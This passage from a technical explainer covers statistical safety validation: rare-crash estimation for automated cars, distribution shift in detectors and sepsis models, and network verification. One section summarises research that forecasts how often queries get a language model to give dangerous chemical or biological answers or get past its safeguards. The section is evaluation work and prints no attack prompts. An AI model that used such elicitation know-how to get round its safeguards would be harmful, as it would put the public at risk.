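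Feng and colleagues also show how such a method can go wrong. In one variant, the network collected its training data with the same traffic behaviour it was learning. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low, so a test that provokes more crashes does not necessarily give a better estimate of their rate.

The researchers then tested a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware on two test tracks, where it encountered simulated vehicles. They reached a margin of 30% after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, and estimated that ordinary traffic would require 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively. These figures need more caution than any others in the paper because the margin is calculated from the crashes in the sample. A kind of crash that never occurred in the 117 urban tests would affect neither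 the estimate nor its margin.

Several of the same researchers have since proposed a test, based on this method, for independent assessors to run. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of Autoware on about 3,500 simulated laps of the urban track. They estimated 0.00301 crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate of 0.000003.

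Although the result for Autoware is clear, it is a weak test of the acceleration. Plain sampling needs about 30 crashes to reach a margin of 30% at 90% confidence. A car that crashes every 330 miles produces that many in 10,000 simulated miles, while a car as safe as a human driver would need ten million miles. The acceleration matters most for cars that safe, and the Autoware result doesn't show how accurate it is for them.

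### What the simulator must get right

The weights correct for drawing cases too often, but not for errors in the simulator, such as a simulated car stopping where a real one would crash. Testers therefore also need evidence that the simulator reproduces the failures in question.

Liu and colleagues compared simulated human drivers with real ones. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's crash data for 2016 to 2021. The simulated mix of crash types and locations was also close to Ann Arbor's.

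The agreement is less impressive than a gap of 2% suggests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes simulated drivers who each sometimes overlook one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjusted the probabilities of these errors over several rounds until the simulated crashes resembled the real statistics. This shows that the model can be fitted to Michigan, but predicting crashes in a place not used for the fitting would be a stronger test. The comparison also concerns human drivers, so it doesn't establish that the simulator reproduces an automated car's mistakes.

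In the Autoware tests, the simulator gave the driving software the exact positions of all other road users. The crash rate therefore excludes crashes caused by the car failing to detect something. This is reasonable for a test of driving decisions, and Liu and colleagues name the realism of simulated sensor data as one of the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality. But this kind of test can't measure how often a sign detector misses signs, because it bypasses the detector.

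Testers can't check a simulator's estimates of the rarest failures against reality without waiting for those failures to happen. They can check its estimates of more frequent events, such as hard braking, near misses or the first levels of a splitting procedure. A simulator that gets near misses wrong probably gets crashes wrong too, but getting near misses right doesn't prove that it gets crashes right.

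The estimate also needs a credible frequency for each scenario. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens in fog at dawn, one taxiway in ten is wet, and one sign in ten is worn. Multiplying these gives the one in 100,000 from the earlier example. But fog and wet ground tend to occur together. If the taxiway is wet on 80% of foggy mornings, the combination is eight times as common, and so are the misses it causes. The calculated standard error would still be 10%, because it measures only the error from choosing cases at random.

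### Scenarios nobody has listed

Developers of automated cars store such frequencies in scenario databases, which describe situations by a few parameters taken from recorded traffic. Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public data set and described each by the distance and speed difference between the vehicles. They then chose 36 test cases, taking more from the dangerous part of the range, and ran each three times.

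Autoware passed all 36 cut-ins but only 6 of the 14 scenarios overall. When someone crossed the road away from a crosswalk, it hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases. This isn't a crash rate for real traffic, because the cases were deliberately difficult and unweighted. The method attaches a 95% confidence level to the passes, but Liu and colleagues assume in their cut-in example that there are no hidden failures near a passed case. If a car can fail between two similar cases that it passes, the confidence level is too high.

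A database also contains only scenarios that somebody has recorded or imagined. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, therefore divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. Developers must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

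Testers can estimate the probability of meeting a new kind of condition by counting the kinds that have appeared only once. Suppose they record 100,000 encounters with signs and find 12 kinds of unusual condition that each occurred in exactly one encounter. If they removed one encounter at random, the chance that it contained a kind of condition absent from all the others would be 12 in 100,000. The Good–Turing estimator uses this figure, 0.00012, as the probability that the next encounter contains a new kind of condition. If the detector missed every sign in such encounters, those misses would amount to 60% of the limit of 0.0002 in the sign-detector example.

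The estimate requires encounters drawn at random from real use, and it depends on how finely the testers divide conditions into kinds. It also covers only conditions that they would recognise as unusual. More data may not help much when there are many very rare kinds. If the testers doubled their records and 22 conditions then appeared only once in the full set, the estimate would fall only from 0.00012 to 0.00011. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that, with such a heavy tail of rare kinds, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may be too expensive, even for a car that is safe enough.

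Tests in realistic traffic can uncover some of these scenarios. In the simulated laps, Autoware sometimes froze in a small roundabout when another car entered at a particular position, and its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. It also stopped in the middle of an intersection because it didn't account for another car's red light and predicted that the car would keep going. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation, so developers may already know about a scenario that is new to the assessor.

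Unknown scenarios remain after release, so ISO 21448 also requires monitoring in the field. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this includes checking whether the estimate of remaining risk was accurate.

### Rare outputs of language models

A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries before users send it billions. The same query can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation to forecast failures that haven't occurred in the test. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only refusals can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

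Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, shows that the tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape for the score −ln(−ln *p*) of each query's elicitation probability *p*, which leads to

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

They fit *C* and *k* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the curve to larger *n*. Suppose *Q* is one in a million for *n* = 100 and one in 10,000 for *n* = 1,000. The logarithm of *Q* has shrunk by a third, and under the formula it shrinks by another third each time *n* grows tenfold. The forecast is about 1 in 460 for 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for 100,000.

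To check their forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. For safety decisions, the method has an important advantage over a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries, because its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases rather than 72%.

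Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Anthropic made all the models, which date from 2024, and employs most of the researchers.

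A deployment can be unsafe even if the maximum elicitation probability is low. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts are reliable only if the tail continues in the same way beyond the test. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always defeats the model's safeguards. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, in which case the ten highest scores would not reveal the phrase. The experiments support extrapolation by up to three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand queries to a billion requires six. The test and deployment queries also came from the same distribution, so the results are weak evidence about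 attackers who change their queries in response to the model's answers.

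## How metrics change when operating data differ from test data

The forecasts for language models and the calculations for the sign detector were based on the assumption that later queries and encounters would come from the same distribution as those in the test. Operating data rarely match test data that closely. A shift can change how common each class is, how common each situation is, or what the correct answer is, and each change affects the metrics differently.

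### When hazards become rarer or more common

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. Its developers test it where 10% of cases contain a hazard, and an operator uses it where 1% do. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 cases at each site.

| | Hazards in 10% of cases | Hazards in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected | 90 | 9 |
| Hazards missed | 10 | 1 |
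| False alarms | 9 | 9.9 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| Precision | 91% | 48% |
| F1 score | 90% | 62% |

Accuracy rises because the detector makes fewer errors on hazard-free cases than on hazards, and the new site has more hazard-free cases. Precision falls by almost half because there are only a tenth as many hazards to detect, while the number of false alarms hardly changes. If π is the share of cases with a hazard, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity, then

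$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

A shift in the opposite direction is more dangerous. If the developers test the detector where hazards are rare and the operator uses it where hazards are common, it misses 10 hazards per 1,000 cases instead of 1. Recall stays at 90%, accuracy falls by less than a percentage point, and precision rises from 48% to 91%, so an operator who watched only precision would think the detector had improved.

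The detector's confidence also becomes misleading. When the share of hazards falls from 10% to 1%, the odds of a hazard fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. The odds that a given alarm is correct fall by the same factor. If alarms with 90% confidence were correct 90% of the time in the test, they will be correct only 45% of the time at the new site.

Recall and specificity stay the same at a new site only if the operator keeps the same threshold and the detector's scores have the same distribution as in the test, both among hazards and among hazard-free cases. Under these conditions, the operator can estimate the new share of hazards without labels. For a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate that raises an alarm in 1.89% of cases, the estimated share is (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 1%. The estimate will be wrong if something else, such as fog, has changed the recall.

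Hospital data often violate these conditions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 hospital visits. The AUC was 0.95 among less urgent emergency patients, of whom 0.1% had sepsis, and 0.74 among patients who needed immediate care, of whom 18.2% had it. The paper notes that the AUC does not depend on how common sepsis is, which is true if nothing else changes. But many of the urgent patients without sepsis were probably also very ill, which would have made them harder to distinguish from patients with sepsis.

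The frequency of each type of request matters for language models too. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's self-harm requests and about twice that share, 4.9%, of its hateful ones. Because hateful requests are also more common, the calculation gives about 69 unrefused hateful requests per million queries, about six times the 11 for self-harm. This assumes that real requests are as hard to recognise as those in the benchmark.

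### When the mix of situations changes

Suppose model A is right in 99% of common situations and 60% of rare ones, while model B is right in 98% and 90%. If rare situations make up a share *w* of use, the overall accuracies are

$$A(w) = 0.99 - 0.39\,w, \qquad B(w) = 0.98 - 0.08\,w$$

A scores higher than B (98.6% to 97.9%) when rare situations are 1% of use, but B scores higher (97.2% to 95.1%) when they are 10%. If *w* is the share of rare situations, the two scores are equal when 0.01 = 0.31*w*, so the ranking reverses at a share of about 3.2%.

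A buyer therefore has to know whether the real share of rare situations is above or below 3.2%. Suppose 4 of 200 recorded cases are rare situations. The best estimate of the share is 2%, which favours A, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. At the lower end A leads by 0.8 points, and at the upper end B leads by about half a point. Testing both models on more cases would not settle the choice, because the uncertainty is about how often rare situations occur in use.

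The same calculation applies to recall, specificity and any other rate that differs between situations.

### Reweighting the test results

Testers who know the new mix can often correct for it without running new tests. They give each case a weight equal to its situation's share in use divided by its share in the test, as in importance sampling. Suppose a test has 990 common cases and 10 rare ones, and rare situations make up 10% of use. Each common case then has a weight of about 0.91 and each rare case a weight of 10. If model A is right on 980 common cases and 6 rare ones, its reweighted accuracy is

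$$\frac{980 \times 0.91 + 6 \times 10}{1{,}000} \approx 95.1\%$$

compared with 98.6% before reweighting. The correction is easy if the developer has kept separate counts for each situation, as CUBICS does. But the result now depends heavily on ten cases. One more correct answer on a rare case would raise A's accuracy by a full percentage point, and the two models are only about two points apart.

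Reweighting fails when a situation is missing from the test, because calculating its weight means dividing by its share of the test, which is zero. If testers leave out the missing situation and rescale the rest, they get 99% for model A and 98% for model B, no matter how common the missing situation is in use. The data support only a range for each model. If the situation makes up 10% of use, A's accuracy is between 89.1%, if it always fails there, and 99.1%, if it never does. B's is between 88.2% and 98.2%. The ranges overlap, so the test can't show which model is better.

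This failure is harder to notice when nobody has labelled the situations. In that case, testers can train a classifier to distinguish test images from operating images and calculate the weights from its output. Every test image gets some weight, so the result looks complete even if fog occurs in operation and the test contains none. Testers should check whether the classifier identifies some operating images with near certainty, because those images probably have no counterpart in the test.

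Reweighting also assumes that the error rate within each situation is the same in use as in the test. If the test's "fog" cases all come from light mist at one airport, reweighting them cannot give the error rate in dense fog at another.

### When the correct answer changes

Suppose an authority reverses the meaning of a sign that appears in 5% of encounters. A network that read every type of sign, including this one, with 98% accuracy now misreads this sign almost every time. Its overall accuracy falls to 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 2%, or 93.2%. The distribution of images has not changed, so every weight is 1 and the reweighted accuracy is still 98%. No correction based only on the inputs can detect this shift, so the testers need new labels, though not necessarily many. A random sample of 200 newly labelled encounters would contain about 14 errors instead of the expected 4.

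In medicine, the correct answer can change when an institution adopts a different definition of a disease. Dutta and colleagues tested one model's scores for the same patients against three official definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. The model was trained on the definition that gave 0.89.

The relation between input and answer can also change when a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that goes together with the correct answer only in some data. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated a classifier that could use an object's shape or its colour. At the strongest setting, colour agreed with the correct answer in 98% of training cases and disagreed with it in 98% of shifted test cases. The classifier's accuracy was nearly 99% on the training data and 14% on the shifted test, while a classifier that used only shape stayed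 at about 85% on both. A complete reversal like this is artificial, but an assessor who saw only data like the training data would have preferred the classifier that could use colour.

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes a less extreme case in an object detector. When the researchers strengthened the link between a vehicle's colour and its type in the training data, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2%, but mAP for trucks fell by 21% on a test without the link.

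Some training methods are meant to adapt a model to a new site by making the new site's inputs resemble the old ones. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that these methods work poorly when shortcuts are present, because they may match backgrounds or colours instead of the features that determine the class. In its comparison, some established adaptation methods did worse than ordinary training.

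### Whether test accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift

New labels are expensive, so it would help if the model that did best on test data also did best after a shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined whether it does in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models. They rescaled the accuracies to stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data, and fitted a straight line. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line explains.

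| Training and test data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | New photos collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, photos in 1,000 classes | New photos collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photos from new camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
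| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from new camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The pattern held for old and new types of model, and for different training times and amounts of data. This helps developers choose between candidates, but most models still lost accuracy under the shift. The size of the loss depended on the slope and position of the line, which differed between shifts. Finding the line requires labelled data from the new distribution, and an assessor who has such data can test the model on it directly.

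*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes estimating accuracy after a shift from how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires no labels. The estimate is useful only where, across models, accuracy on the shifted data is linearly related to accuracy on the original test data.

Miller and colleagues also found an exception in medical images. They tested models on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread, using images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals in the training data scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at the new one.

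Later work found shifts where the model that does better on the ordinary test does worse on the shifted data. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) assembled natural, correctly labelled photos on which accuracy fell by about 20% when accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%. The researchers picked the photos for this property, so the result shows that such a shift is possible, but not how common it is. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to reverse the correlation between accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy on shifted data.

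In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues argued that higher accuracy on familiar data can go with lower accuracy on new data, and that earlier studies had missed such reversals because of how they chose their models. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks on Camelyon17, using ten random starting points and one to ten rounds of training for each network, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, models that were more accurate at the hospitals used in training were less accurate at the new one. The pattern disappeared when they pooled the networks and kept only the models with ten rounds of training. They also found reversals in four of five other data sets. A developer who always keeps the version with the highest test accuracy may therefore discard the one that would do best elsewhere.

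The benchmarks may also be too mild. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most leading benchmarks for distribution shift lack the kind of shift that makes a shortcut harmful. A high correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on such a benchmark would then reflect the benchmark as much as the models.

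An average over the shifted data can also hide a reversal, where models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on part of the shifted data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth with 71,433 images. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar images and accuracy on the new ones was 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of the new images with the lowest possible correlation. It found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. Models with better overall results did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

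The search was designed to find a negative correlation, but the result isn't just an artifact of that design. Salaudeen and colleagues checked the subset on models that the search hadn't used, and random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The size of the harm is less clear. For the overall correlation to reach 0.86, the models must have differed much more on the other 16,433 images than on the subset, so the correlation of −0.60 could reflect only small losses in accuracy on the subset's 55,000 images. The subsets were much smaller in some other benchmarks, and one contained only 6% of the images.

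Teney and colleagues suggest that models with higher test accuracy also tend to be more accurate on new data when the shift is mild, but may be less accurate when it is severe. This fits most of the evidence for both patterns. New photos collected in the same way as the old ones are a mild shift, while a hospital with different staining and scanning methods can be a severe one. A developer can use test accuracy to choose between models when the shift is mild, but the certified figure still has to come from labelled data that represent the new conditions.

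### The Epic sepsis model at new hospitals

In medicine, external validation means testing a model on patients from institutions that played no part in its development. A well-known example is a sepsis model that Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released in 2018 and hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

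In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The gap between the two results therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change in how sepsis was defined. Later studies still support the low figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 over 922,754 cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external validation results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

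In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set the alarm threshold at each one so that recall was 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
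|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUC was close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But the thresholds differed so much between hospitals that one couldn't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

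Two shifts between Oregon and MetroHealth had opposite effects on precision. Sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon. That difference alone would have lowered precision from 26% to about 8%, according to the precision formula. Precision at MetroHealth was 20% because specificity was 96% instead of 88%. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at predicting sepsis that starts before a patient reaches hospital, and MetroHealth had more such cases. A hospital that predicted its precision from its own sepsis rate and another hospital's specificity could therefore be far off.

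On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores were unreliable. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower recall there from 60% to 42%. All four sites had also adjusted the model to their own data first, so the study did not measure how an unadjusted model performs at a new hospital.

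### Bounds for every distribution within a distance

External validation covers only the sites that take part. A developer can instead try to limit the damage from every shift up to a certain size. Miller and colleagues give the classical form of such a bound, in which *D* is the test distribution, *D*′ is the distribution in use, and *d* is a distance between them:

$$\left|\text{acc}_D - \text{acc}_{D'}\right| \le d(D, D')$$

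The total variation distance between the test and operating distributions limits how far accuracy can fall in use. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If a system is 98% accurate in the test and the distance is at most 0.05, its accuracy in use is at least 93%. This guarantee covers every operating distribution within that distance, including one that shifts use towards exactly the cases where the system fails.

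Another option is to limit how much more common any group of cases can become. If no group becomes more than *k* times as common, the error rate can't grow by more than a factor of *k*. The table applies both limits to a system with a 2% error rate in the test.

| Change | Total variation distance | Highest error rate | Largest increase of any group | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare situations rise from 1% to 10% | 0.09 | 11% | 10 times | 20% |
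| Hazards fall from 10% to 1% | 0.09 | 11% | 1.1 times | 2.2% |
| A new situation takes up 0.1% of use | 0.001 | 2.1% | Unlimited | No useful bound |
| A sign in 5% of encounters changes its meaning | 0.05 | 7% | Unlimited | No useful bound |
| All images become slightly darker | Up to 1 | 100% | Unlimited | No useful bound |

A shift that is small by one measure can be enormous by the other, so a guarantee against "moderate shifts" has no definite meaning unless the developer specifies the distance. In an extreme case, slightly darker images may hardly affect the system, but both measures treat them as entirely new inputs. Distances that measure how much each image has changed, for example in brightness, suit this kind of shift better, but a bound based on them also needs a guaranteed limit on how quickly the system's errors can increase as images change.

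The changed sign shows why the distance must cover inputs and correct answers together. The distance between the images alone is zero, which would wrongly suggest that accuracy can't change. *Agreement-on-the-Line* mentions another distance, related to how often models disagree. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, but because it doesn't use the correct answers, it can't detect a change in them.

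Total variation is also very hard to measure for images. Two sets of photos usually have no image in common, so a direct comparison gives the maximum distance of 1 even if both sets come from the same camera on the same day. Developers can instead compare a few recorded attributes, such as visibility and airport, but this misses any difference the attributes don't record.

For rare failures, the permitted total variation distance is tiny. If the sign detector has a miss rate of 0.00005 and the limit is 0.0002, the distance may be at most 0.00015. A new condition that affects 2 encounters in 10,000 would exceed it. Limiting the growth of each group of encounters is more practical here, because the detector would stay within its limit as long as no group became more than four times as common. This approach doesn't cover conditions absent from the test distribution, so the developer would have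 to deal with those separately.

### What a certificate should state about shift

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, certify separate groups of answers. Like the confidence statements in TÜV Austria's scheme, their certificates hold only for the distribution that the developer fixed before the test. To let an operator judge whether a certified figure applies somewhere else, a certificate should include:

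- The source of the test cases, with places, dates and the sampling procedure.
- Recall and specificity as separate figures, together with the share of hazards in the test, so that an operator can recalculate precision and the number of missed hazards.
- The result and the number of cases for each situation, and the range of situation shares for which the overall figure holds.
- The definition of a correct answer and the cases that the testers excluded.
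- For a bound over many distributions, the distance, its permitted size, and evidence that the expected changes are smaller.

Model A's accuracy of 98.6%, measured on test data with 1% rare situations, could be reported as "at least 98%, as long as rare situations make up no more than 2.5% of use". An operator can check this condition by counting how often rare situations occur, without labelling any answers. The statement also assumes that A's accuracy within each situation stays the same, which only new labels can confirm.

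The margin between the measured error rate and the limit also matters, because a shift can use it up. Priye and colleagues consider a developer who certifies 50 groups at once, with a 10% limit on each group's error rate. If the true rate is 5%, each group has an 80% chance of passing with 450 test answers. If a shift raises the rate to 9%, the group still meets the limit, but it would need 13,407 answers to have the same chance of passing a new test.

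## What each kind of robustness test proves

A margin below the limit can allow for some changes in how often situations occur, but it doesn't show how a network reacts when the images themselves change, for example because of a scratched lens or a sticker on a sign. Engineers study such changes with mathematical proofs, random noise, deliberate attacks and artificial bad weather, and each method supports a different claim.

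### Proofs about every input in a region

In formal verification, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet. A program called a solver then searches for an input in the region that violates the condition. The solver may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time, in which case the result is inconclusive.

The simplest solvers calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

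$$y = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1)$$

and the engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the ranges only show that *y* is at most 2. But the two terms can't both be large. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, the second term is zero and *y* is at most 1, and the opposite case gives the same limit. Splitting the problem into cases therefore proves the property. The number of cases can double with every neuron that might be on or off, so a network with 300 neurons could require up to 2³⁰⁰ of them. Modern solvers avoid most of these cases by calculating tighter ranges first.

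The classic application is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each of its 45 networks has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and chooses one of five advisories. Researchers check, for example, that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 186 such combinations of network and property in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Some of these checks took days when researchers first ran them, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

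Because ACAS Xu has only five inputs, a proof of a single property can cover a large part of the situations it will meet in service. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (Belkacem et al., EASA, 2024), the MLEAP project's report, treats such systems as an exception to the rule that proofs hold only locally. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, so a proof about it usually shows only that no tiny change to one particular image alters its answer.

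Eleven teams entered the competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), up from eight in the previous one. The largest network had 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for each ACAS Xu network. Some of the properties for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change, so its inclusion doesn't mean that solvers can prove useful properties of any network of this size. Other tasks in the competition also involve very small changes. In one, a camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range, and the networks are small vision transformers whose accuracy on unaltered images is only about 60%.

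The share of tasks that a solver completes doesn't estimate how many ordinary images are safe. The vision transformer tasks exclude images with known counterexamples and images that were easy to verify.

Proofs about individual images also provide no evidence about how a network will perform in a new place. The competition includes three traffic-sign networks and, for each, questions about small changes to three German test images. The most accurate of these networks correctly classifies 96% of German signs but only 82% of Chinese ones.

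A proof can cover more than individual images if a second network, which generates the images, is attached to the one being tested. For a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, Ladner and colleagues describe a generator with four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers representing the surroundings. A solver can then examine whole ranges of positions and headings. The proof covers every image the generator can produce from those ranges, but a real camera may record images that the generator can't produce.

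Even a correct proof applies to an idealised network. Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer rounds its results, so an output very close to a limit could fall on the wrong side of it. Solvers can also contain bugs, so two of the competition's tasks include problems with known answers. An assessor should ask for the exact region and condition the proof covers, the version of the network and how rounding was treated. "Formally verified" on its own is too broad a claim even for ACAS Xu, because proving properties of single advisories doesn't prove that a series of advisories will keep two aircraft apart.

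### A guaranteed radius from random noise

Randomised smoothing can be applied to networks that are too large for solvers. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and takes the most frequent answer. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines the resulting smoothed classifier *g* as

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

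where *f* is the original network, *c* is a class and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Suppose the network answers "no-entry sign" for at least a share *p* of the noisy copies, and an attacker then changes the image by δ. The noisy copies move with the image, so some of them may cross into a region where the network gives another answer. The share falls fastest if the boundary of that region is flat and lies at a right angle to the attacker's change. For the original share to be *p*, such a boundary must be at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. After the attack, the share is still at least

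$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above one half, so the answer can't change, as long as the size of the attacker's change is less than the certified radius

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give a more general formula that also uses an upper bound on the share of the second most frequent answer. The two formulas give the same result when that bound is 1 − *p*.

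With noise of 0.25 and a lower bound of 0.99 on the top answer's share, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58. The developer has to estimate the share by sampling. If 688 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the lower bound is 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. Even 100,000 identical answers would increase the radius to only 0.95.

The radius limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every value by 0.0015, less than half a brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, reaches the radius of 0.58. Light haze would far exceed it. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates of this type are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts.

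Developers usually report *certified accuracy at a radius*, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and with a certified radius at least that large. Suppose 640 of 1,000 test images have a certified radius of at least 0.5, and the classifier labels 600 of these correctly. Its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 60%. The guarantee also holds for the other 40 images, but for them it means that small changes won't correct the wrong label.

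A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture would receive a robustness certificate for each one. Cullen and colleagues point out that an image already manipulated by an attacker can also receive a certificate. They warn that attackers can use certificates to guide their search for such images, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

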